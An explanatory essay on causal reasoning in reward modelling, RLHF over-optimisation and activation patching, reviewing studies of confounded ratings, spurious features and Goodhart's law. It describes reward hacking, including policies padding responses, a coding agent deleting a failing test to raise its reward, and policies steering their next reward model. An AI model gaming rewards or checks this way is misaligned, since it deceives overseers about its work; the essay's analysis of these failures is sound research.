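The proof assumes no confounding, so the raters who saw a comparison would on average judge it as all raters would. Overlap ensures that each comparison has such raters, and consistency means that their recorded labels match those judgments. The preference rate among them is then a causal effect, and applying the inverse of σ to it gives the difference in rewards.

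Assigning comparisons to raters at random guarantees the second assumption. Developers who use chat logs need some other reason to believe it.

### Raters who write their own prompts

AI companies employ full-time annotators, but it would be cheaper to show users two answers to their own prompts and ask which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to use such data. It focuses mainly on quality control, estimating how attentive each user is and filtering the data accordingly. But the data may be confounded even if every user is attentive.

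In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, some users are medical experts. Their questions are more niche and lead to answers full of jargon, which they also like more than other users do. Expertise therefore affects both the treatment and the label.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of users are experts but that experts write 80% of the niche questions. Experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 90% of the time, and other users do so 20% of the time. In the logs, the technical answer wins 76% of comparisons on niche questions. If the developers had assigned those questions to users at random, it would have won 27%. A reward model fitted to the logs would score the technical answer about 1.2 higher than the plain one, while a model fitted to the randomised data would score it about 1.0 lower.

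If the developers know who the experts are, they can estimate preferences separately for experts and non-experts. This requires overlap within each group, so some non-experts must have judged answers to niche questions.

Frauen and colleagues instead treat only the pair of responses as the treatment, and the prompt as context to adjust for. This changes the conclusion about the medical example. If the chatbot receives only the prompt, its responses can't otherwise depend on who is asking, so the pairs are effectively random among people who asked the same question. The 76% is then a causal effect for the people who ask niche questions. It is also the effect the developers need if the same kinds of people ask those questions after release. It would be misleading if different kinds of people asked them, for example because a hospital gave the chatbot to patients.

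Adjusting for the prompt does not always solve the problem, because the chatbot may also respond to a user's history, and users may be more likely to give a label when they feel strongly. Frauen and colleagues warn about labels missing for reasons connected to the preferences themselves.

### From whole texts to features

The overlap assumption cannot realistically hold for the texts themselves, because almost every prompt and response is unique and developers want rewards for texts that nobody has rated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only among the texts' latent features, such as topic, accuracy, tone and length, and they assume that these features include everything about a text that affects its rating. The expected label for a new comparison is then the average label for past comparisons with the same features.

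Preferences also depend on features of the prompt. The best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story, so a model that learned a single preferred length would misjudge at least one of them.

The weaker form of overlap can still fail. For example, complete answers are rarely short, and answers about work are rarely informal. If two features always occur together, no analysis of the comparisons can show which one the raters care about. Nobody has a full list of the features either, so the reward model has to learn them, and it may learn one that only accompanies what raters value.

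### Two experiments on overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how reward models perform when overlap is poor. Their first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled each comparison with this formula instead of using human raters. They built training sets of 15,000 comparisons, varying how strongly the two features were correlated. They gave the reward models the texts and labels but not the feature scores.

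The researchers tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation as its training data ("matched"), and on comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better ("shifted").

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on matched data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

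A developer who looked only at the matched data would hardly notice a problem. A high correlation is not unusual either; it is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset.

The shifted comparisons are hard because their outcomes depend on how much weight each feature gets. When one response is better on both features, it wins whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that comparison. In a simplified version of the experiment with normally distributed features, each response is better on one feature in half of all comparisons when the correlation is 0, but in only 14% when it is 0.9.

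Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem, not a failure of identification. Even at a correlation of 0.9, some comparisons reveal the weights, so enough data would determine them. Correlation also can't explain the whole gap between the two columns, because the gap is already almost five points when the correlation is 0. Perhaps the responses in the shifted comparisons are more evenly matched, since each has an advantage.

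The second experiment was about confounding by rater. It used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters asked for help and judged how helpful the responses were, while others tried to provoke harmful responses and judged how harmless they were. Siththaranjan and others had added synthetic labels for how each comparison would come out under the other objective. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective.

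The experiment compared three designs. The basic model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model computed one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training rewarded representations that made this prediction difficult. The aim was to stop the model from relying on the type of prompt.

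The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness rater judging an ordinary request for help.

| Prompts that match the rater's objective in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The designs based on causal reasoning did better when the training data included some mismatched cases. When it included none, all three models fell below 55%, and the adversarial model was slightly the worst, though it still scored 68.4% on matched cases. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the training set contained no judgements of ordinary requests by harmlessness raters, and nothing in it determined what those judgements would be.

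The experiment is also kinder to the models than real chat logs would be, since it told them each rater's objective.

### Building causal assumptions into reward models

Other researchers have tried to make reward models ignore "spurious" features, which correlate with people's choices but do not make a response better. Any such method needs information about which features are spurious, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it.

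Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, rely on the developer to name the feature. They want a response to get the same reward it would have got if its length, for example, had been different. This is a level 3 property, and checking it would require counterfactual versions of each response. Instead, they use a level 1 substitute, sorting responses into groups by length and penalising the model if the distribution of rewards differs between groups.

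Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a necessary condition for the property they want, but it isn't always necessary. Their argument assumes that length is independent of the parts of a response that it doesn't affect. That assumption fails in the shared-cause model, where the chatbot's knowledge makes responses both longer and better. A reward model that judged quality perfectly would still give long responses higher rewards, so the penalty would train it away from recognising quality.

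Their results are mixed in a way that fits this concern. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of winning responses and 20% of losing ones. After training with an ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. A version of the method that applies the penalty separately to winners and losers reduced this to 19.78%, and a version that applies it to all responses together reduced it to 62.64%. (The users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the test measures reliance on a stock phrase, not willingness to agree with mistakes.)

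On film reviews in which positive opinions always came with a particular topic, the first version reduced the bias but also lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 58%. The second version raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take the opposite approach with a method called Crome, which doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to treat two answers as tied when they are paired with an unrelated question that neither helps answer.

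One model trained with Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known winners. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, scored 82.5%. The largest gain was in safety. However, Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of six combinations of base model and training method, and on difficult chat in three of them.

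Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious features. One condition is that the qualities that matter never affect the spurious features. But elsewhere in the paper they note that making an answer clearer can change its length.

Crome intervenes on the text, but no person judges the new pairs. The language model's output determines what counts as an improvement, and therefore the label. The comparisons add the language model's assessment of quality to the data, but no new evidence about what raters prefer. The same is true of *DynaCF* (2026), which edits superficial features of responses using fixed rules.

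It is also true of "ties", pairs of responses that differ only in spurious features and that developers label equally good. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why developers might want them. In a simplified model of DPO, a chatbot comes to rely on a spurious feature if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with features that matter. More comparisons from the same source don't change either condition. This is compatible with Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's point about unlimited data, which concerns what the data could determine rather than what a particular kind of model learns.

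In a tie, each response wins half the time, so the spurious feature doesn't predict the winner. A tie's effect on training depends on how strongly the model prefers one of the two responses, and is zero if it has no preference. Moya and colleagues found that choosing ties by taking this into account reduces reliance on spurious features about as much as choosing them at random, but requires fewer ties.

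*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model intended to work without anyone naming features. It splits its representation of a response into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, from which an adversarial network should be unable to predict people's choices. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 83.0% to 85.6% for mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue. When the researchers added a stock opening phrase mostly to preferred responses, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on the original task's test data, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

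These gains are useful, but the "causal" part is only whatever predicts the labels. Training uses only recorded comparisons, so it could not distinguish the shared-cause model from the length-effect model. The improvement probably comes largely from limiting how much information the model can keep about each response. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no split into two parts, lost only 4.0 points in the same test.

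Raters could supply the missing information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking them for short explanations of their choices, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks. If a rater says she preferred one attempt because it avoided collisions, the reward model learns to focus on features related to collisions. The model's accuracy after a distribution shift was up to 1.5 times that of other methods. The approach assumes that raters know why they made their choices.

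### What randomised comparisons can establish

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in one feature and having people judge them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions reduces the risk that people are reacting to a side effect of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

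The reward models and language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the majority of human evaluators in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with them more than half the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which could have taught the models to favor jargon. But when jargon was the main difference between two responses, the evaluators chose the one with jargon much less often than the reward models did.

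Further training on extra pairs reduced the disagreement to 32.5%. The researchers again chose the labels for these pairs, and the response with the added feature always lost.

The human judgements are level 2 evidence about ratings because they show how adding jargon changes what these people choose, if the rewriting changed little else. With random assignment and enough pairs, developers could learn the average effect of any feature they know how to vary. This contradicts the view that preference learning must stay at level 1, but it supports Pearl's underlying point, because the extra information comes from the experiment and not from a better way of fitting the data.

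But ratings can differ from quality. Suppose every rater favours responses with bullet points. Perhaps bullet points make responses more useful, or perhaps all the raters overrate them by the same amount. Ferrara and colleagues prove that we cannot tell which from the votes. In their model, each rater k adds a bias θ_k to the reward of any response that has the feature, here bullet points. If we raise the true reward of the feature by c and lower every rater's bias by c, the probability of every vote stays the same. We can therefore learn from the votes that one rater is more biased than another, but not how biased the raters are on average.

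Randomising the pairs does not distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same votes for every possible pair. Frauen and colleagues similarly argue that when an automated judge favours long responses, having it judge more examples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity unless there are unbiased human labels for comparison.

Ferrara and colleagues tested what happens when DPO treats a shared bias as quality. They ended each response with a first name and simulated raters who, on average, favoured names associated with women. The starting model used such names about half the time, and after DPO the probability rose to 0.96. Their method, BA-DPO, which estimates the bias separately, removed 81% to 95% of the shift across two models and two kinds of name.

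In a test on response length with real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Another method, R-DPO, removed 77% to 89% of it, but then favoured the shorter response too strongly to match the raters' choices. Token counts alone cannot show which method produced responses of the right length, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

BA-DPO works only for features that the developer names in advance, and the developer must also decide how much of the shared preference to treat as bias. The default target is the feature's frequency in the starting model, but the developer can set a different one, such as using men's and women's names equally often. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the developer cannot derive from the labels.

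For some kinds of response, developers could measure benefits directly. They could randomly give people with a health question either a technical or a plain answer and check a month later who had followed the right treatment. This would also be level 2 evidence, but about a different outcome. If people preferred the technical answer but followed the treatment better after reading the plain one, a reward model trained on their ratings would correctly predict their choices and still score the less useful answer higher. The reward model would also have been trained only on responses from earlier chatbots, and a chatbot trained to earn high rewards may write quite different ones.

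## What changes when a system is optimised against a learned reward?

A reward model learns to predict how raters judge the responses of an earlier chatbot. Developers then train a new chatbot, called the policy, to earn high rewards, and the policy determines which features the responses have. The reward model now has to predict how raters would judge responses if the policy gave them certain features, which is a level 2 question, but it learned from data in which nobody had set those features.

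### A policy that only makes responses longer

Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are good, and 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones are long. Raters approve exactly the good ones. A reward model whose only input is length will learn that raters approve 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones, which is correct for this chatbot. The table shows the reward model's predictions for two new policies.

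| Policy | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbot | 50% | 50% |
| Makes every response good; 80% are long, as before | 68% | 100% |
| Makes every response long and improves none | 80% | 50% |

The reward model scores padding higher than real improvement. In Pearl's notation, P(approve | long) is 0.8 but P(approve | do(long)) is 0.5, because approval depends on quality and padding doesn't change quality. A developer who watched only the reward would see it rise from 50% to 80% and think training was going well.

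Real reward models read the whole text, which is usually all the rater sees too. A reward model that exactly predicted raters' reactions to every possible text would be right no matter which policy wrote the text. But reward models learn approximations, which may work only on texts like those in the training data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this to explain over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Even with unlimited data, standard training finds the best approximation for the original chatbot's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

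Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. Each comparison counts more if the new policy is more likely than the original chatbot to write those two responses. The same idea can be applied to single responses in the length example. Bad long responses make up 10% of the old data but 50% of the padding policy's output, so they get a weight of 5. Good long responses get a weight of 1.25, and short ones get 0. The weighted approval rate for long responses is then 50%, which is correct, and was found without any new ratings. As with the hospital records, an adjustment has produced a level 2 answer from level 1 data.

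The method did better than standard training and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It requires overlap, which language models satisfy in theory because they give every text a probability above zero. But the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove gets looser as the largest weight grows. If the original chatbot would write a certain kind of response only once in a billion attempts, no realistic dataset contains any to reweight.

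### Goodhart's law and the difference between selecting and intervening

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** picking the highest scores also picks out cases where the measure happened to err upwards.
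- **Extremal:** the relationship between the measure and the goal is different at extreme scores.
- **Causal:** acting on the system breaks the relationship.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other goals exploits the measure.

Padding is a causal case that they call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure without affecting the goal, such as when a teacher changes her students' grades. In another causal case, the teacher trains general test-taking skills. Her students' scores may rise on two different tests, but the correlation between the scores is likely to fall because she has changed one of the traits that made the same students do well on both.

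*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses response length to illustrate causal Goodhart, with informativeness as the shared cause of length and quality. In its experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart, so a graph of reward against quality may not distinguish them.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. If a developer samples several responses from the original chatbot and picks a long one, length is still evidence of quality, and the chosen response has an 80% chance of being good. This assumes that quality varies between responses to the same question. If quality depends only on whether the chatbot knows the subject, picking the longest response doesn't improve quality.

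Training with a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot falls somewhere in between. According to the DPO formula, the policy that best balances reward against this penalty keeps the original chatbot's relative probabilities for any two responses with equal reward. If the reward depends only on length, that policy writes more long responses, but the same share of them are good. In theory, then, it selects long responses rather than padding short ones. But training adjusts parameters that affect all responses at once, so the policy may learn to pad anyway.

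### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Whether a reward leads to improvement or gaming depends partly on which is easier. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study this for people. In their example, a software company screens job applicants with a classifier that looks at contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by changing what they do. An applicant with features x chooses the change a that maximises

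f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the classifier's score and c is the cost of the change. Miller and colleagues say that the classifier incentivises improvement if the applicants' average skill rises as a result, and gaming if it doesn't. If contributing to projects makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. If contributions are only a sign of skill, they won't. The correlation between contributions and skill could be the same in both cases.

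Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that always finds a classifier that leads to improvement, or correctly reports that none exists, could also be used to discover causal directions. Suppose A and B are directly linked, but we don't know which affects the other. We use the procedure to look for a classifier that will raise B when people can change only A. Such a classifier exists if A affects B but not if B affects A, so the result tells us the causal direction. Since observational data do not generally determine these directions, they do not generally determine which incentives are good either.

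The proof assumes that setting a cause to a suitable value can always raise the average of its effect. This assumption fails for the divided raters, who all cared about length even though length had no average effect on approval. The theorem also doesn't imply that finding good incentives is impossible, since experiments or background knowledge can supply the causal information, and a particular reward may work by luck.

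A reward based on a symptom of quality can even lead to improvement. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which changing the symptom together with its cause takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. A length reward would improve a chatbot if the easiest way to write more were to learn more about the subject, but padding is probably easier for a language model.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

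In the length example, the reward model still treats length as evidence of quality after the policy starts controlling length. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mistake in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence and can act by carrying out their own predictions.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability is 1/2. The location of the prize is a confounder that determined the expert's choice but has no effect on the model's.

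The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

- If the expert acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- If the model acted: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula omits P(a | θ), the term through which the expert's choice of action gives evidence about θ, so the model can still learn about θ from the consequences of its action, but not from having chosen it.

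Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as evidence, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best rises from 20% to 33%, despite the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Models that treated their choices as evidence mostly played a wrong arm in two of the three runs, while models that treated them as interventions were mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three.

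For a language model, the words it has generated are actions and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that wrongly tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects the chatbot, but it soon repeats the error because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence of what is on the menu. The problem is small unless the user's words leave the hidden facts ambiguous.

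To train a model that avoids this, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own action at each step, then ask the expert what the right action would have been. The training loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the expert's action, but the interaction continues from the model's own action. They call this "counterfactual teaching", although the model learns the next action given do(its own past actions), which is at level 2.

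Recordings of the expert generally cannot replace the expert. Once the model chooses an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Another recording may begin with the model's action, but the hidden facts may have been different then. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve this without assumptions about the confounder.

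### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

Developers can collect ratings of the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. In the length example, raters would approve half of the padded responses, and the retrained model would no longer predict 80% approval. The policy made the responses long, so the new ratings are level 2 evidence about what padding does. But they contain no information about short responses, since the policy no longer writes any. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly says that online preference training can expose errors that a fixed dataset hides, but covers only what the policy produces.

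In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each round consisted of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the preferences in place of people, and the reward models under test had 70 or 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues could therefore compare the reward the policy was trained to maximise with the gold model's score.

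In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every design. It worked best to train each reward model on the data from all rounds and to restart the policy from the original chatbot each time. When each round continued from the previous policy, early damage was hard to undo. In one such design, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

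Penalising a policy for moving away from its starting model before online training does not necessarily reduce later exploitation of the reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines policies trained with DPO under a weak, medium or strong penalty of this kind, and then trained online against a reward model. The measured damage from exploiting the reward model was 31.1 after the weak penalty, 43.0 after the medium one and 145.8 after the strong one. The paper attributes this to a strong penalty making the policy's responses less varied, which pushes them outside the reward model's training data. But by the paper's own measure, the responses after a strong penalty were slightly closer to that data, so the cause remains unclear.

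### When the policy influences its next reward model

With repeated feedback, the policy's responses become training data for the reward model that will score it in the next round. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the resulting data. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the reward model's parameters after it has fitted that data. A foresighted policy would maximise

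F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

where J is the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Changing θ affects F in two ways: it changes the responses, and it changes the reward model that will score them. Standard training accounts only for the first. Gauthier and colleagues show that accounting for both is equivalent to giving each response y to a prompt x the reward

r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

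Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when this response gets slightly more weight in training, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward fastest. Their product, the "parameter-steering" term, therefore estimates how the response will affect the policy's future rewards.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response. Retraining on accurate new labels will tend to lower that response's reward, so a policy optimised to account for retraining gains less by producing it. If the policy is optimised without accounting for this effect, it will exploit the overrated response, and may be exploiting a different error by the time retraining has corrected the first. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

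Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term:

−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

U is the response's true value, and the last factor measures how easily retraining can change the response's reward. Developers don't know U, so a second version instead uses the change in a response's reward between two successive reward models. If the reward fell, the method treats the response as overrated.

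In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a known true value, standard training drifted away from the best action, while the version of FPO that uses U converged to it. But a larger reward model also mostly eliminated the collapse under standard training, and keeping all past data brought it close to the best action. These results fit Wolf and colleagues' findings, and suggest that collapse is mainly a danger when the reward model is too simple or is no longer trained on old data.

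Gauthier and colleagues then trained a billion-parameter language model for 500 steps. A frozen language model of the same size provided the preferences, and another language model judged the final answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the first version of FPO beat standard training 63% of the time, but it had the advantage of access to the source of the preferences when choosing between responses. The more practical version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results depend on the seed.

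The theory does not guarantee that foresight brings a policy closer to the true goal. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. Accurate labels limit this, but if some responses mislead raters, a policy that accounts for its influence on the next reward model could be rewarded for producing more of them.

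### What acting does not teach

A policy that acts and receives rewards can learn how its actions affect those rewards without learning how they affect the goal that the rewards stand for. The length example shows this if we change it so that raters also approve half of the bad responses that are long. Making every response long then gets 75% approval and making every response short gets 50%, but only half of the responses are good in either case.

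Fresh feedback would confirm that length raises approval, and the reward model would correctly learn to reward length. More ratings would not show whether length helps users, as with the bullet points that raters might all overrate. Wolf and colleagues could not have detected this kind of failure, because they treated the source of the labels as the true goal. Gauthier and colleagues did the same in their simulation. Their language model experiment had a separate judge of truthfulness, but they used it only to compare the training methods.

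The same gap exists without human ratings. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when a program passes its tests, and it discovers that deleting a failing test raises the reward. It has learned a true causal fact about its environment. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart does not require misunderstanding how the system works. An agent that understood the tests better might find more ways around them.

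## Does activation patching show an effect or a counterfactual?

Ratings and rewards are evidence about what a model does. To find out how the model does it, researchers intervene on its activations, often by patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim of this research as completely specifying a network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode. Whether patching can support such a specification depends partly on whether its results are average effects (level 2) or counterfactuals about particular runs (level 3).

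### One experiment, step by step

A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

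The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and researchers measure success by subtracting John's logit from Mary's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a patching experiment as three runs of the model.

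1. **Clean run:** run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", and run the model again.
3. **Patched run:** run the model on the corrupted sentence, but replace one head's output with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If LD is Mary's logit minus John's, the normalised recovery score is

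Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −2.1 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 1.4 of the 7 points between the first two runs, so its score is 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that this head's output alone restored the original behaviour, and a negative score would mean that it pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

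Wang and colleagues had already used several methods to find a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Among its main heads, some detect a repeated name, the "S-inhibition" heads then reduce attention to that name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and flagged the heads with unusually large effects. These included three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

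The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name instead of swapping it, a head in the first layer that normally helps with the task appeared to harm it. In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network by giving it inputs unlike those it normally receives.

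### Ablation, steering and probes

There are several ways to ablate a component, or switch it off. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated while preserving the fact that a name is present.

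Steering adds a multiple of a vector to a model's activations, for example to make the model refuse more requests. If refusals rise as the multiple grows, the vector gives developers a way to control refusal. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the vector may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

Ablation, steering and patching all change the network's computation. A probe only records it, and a three-unit network shows why that matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that takes a number x and computes

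h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x. A probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no connection to the output, so changing h₁ would not change the output. The part-of-speech information in BERT was a less extreme case.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect according to the route it takes. Suppose a drug helps patients partly by lowering their blood pressure. To isolate that route, a doctor would want to know how a patient would do without the drug but with the blood pressure it would have given her. The doctor can't observe this, because the same patient would have to take the drug and not take it.

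The equivalent in a network is the patched run, where the change of prompt corresponds to the drug and the patched component to blood pressure. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) therefore calls the resulting change in output an indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) applies this framework to hidden interactions between several components.

A component can also affect the output through more than one path. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it feeds into a chosen later component. They found that the name movers affect the output directly, while the S-inhibition heads affect it through the name movers. Two other heads directly make the model less likely to predict the right name.

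Ordinary activation patching can miss whether one component affects another directly or through a third. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two arrangements of components A, B and C. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B boosts or weakens the signal. Both can look the same when researchers patch whole components, but path patching would reveal a direct connection from A to C only in the second.

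### Does a network need a further structural model?

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at level 2, intervention. They say a counterfactual also requires a structural model that specifies which variables stay fixed, and they leave open when patching a transformer meets that requirement.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) weakens this objection by observing that, in one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, because its weights and equations determine all of its activations. They can also measure and change each variable exactly, which they can't do with the weather or a brain. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a network as a structural causal model in which the input is the only background factor, so nothing is random once the input and the intervention are fixed.

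This removes the first step of Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, because the researcher has recorded the input and has no background factors left to infer. She only has to replace the activation and run the remaining layers. Nobody could rerun one of the indifferent or divided raters, but a researcher can run the same network on the same input as often as she likes. (Random sampling of words in longer answers adds a complication.)

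A patch on a single recorded run therefore gives a level 3 answer if the question is about activations. This includes Joshi and colleagues' own level 3 example, about making the model refuse a prompt that had jailbroken it. Finding a suitable change may take a long search, but testing a candidate takes one forward pass. Joshi and colleagues also define a component as necessary on an input if setting it to zero would have changed the output, which can be tested with a zero ablation on one prompt.

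The network itself is the structural model that a counterfactual requires. Researchers still have to choose whether later attention heads respond to the patch or keep their original values, but they can compute the counterfactual that each choice defines.

The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* calls an activation counterfactual if the component would not have had it on that input without an intervention. By that definition, every patch that changes an activation is counterfactual, whether the researcher wants to explain one run or estimate an average effect.

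### From activations to concepts

Joshi and colleagues' objection is much stronger when the question is about a concept, such as what GPT-2 Small would have output if it had treated Mary as the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for the position where it first appeared. We could change either signal or both, and changing the position signal has the larger effect. The weights determine the output after each change, but not which change counts as treating Mary as the repeated name.

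The choice of source prompt affects what a patch can show. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. If a source prompt changes both the landmark and the language, a successful patch doesn't show which of them the patched component represents.

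A counterfactual about a concept needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a simpler model. Someone has to propose this map before patching can test what follows from it.

### One run and many

Most papers report patching scores averaged over many prompts. Asiaee defines such a score as an expected value over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions, and gives confidence bounds for it. The expected value is a level 2 quantity, even though each number in the average is an exact counterfactual.

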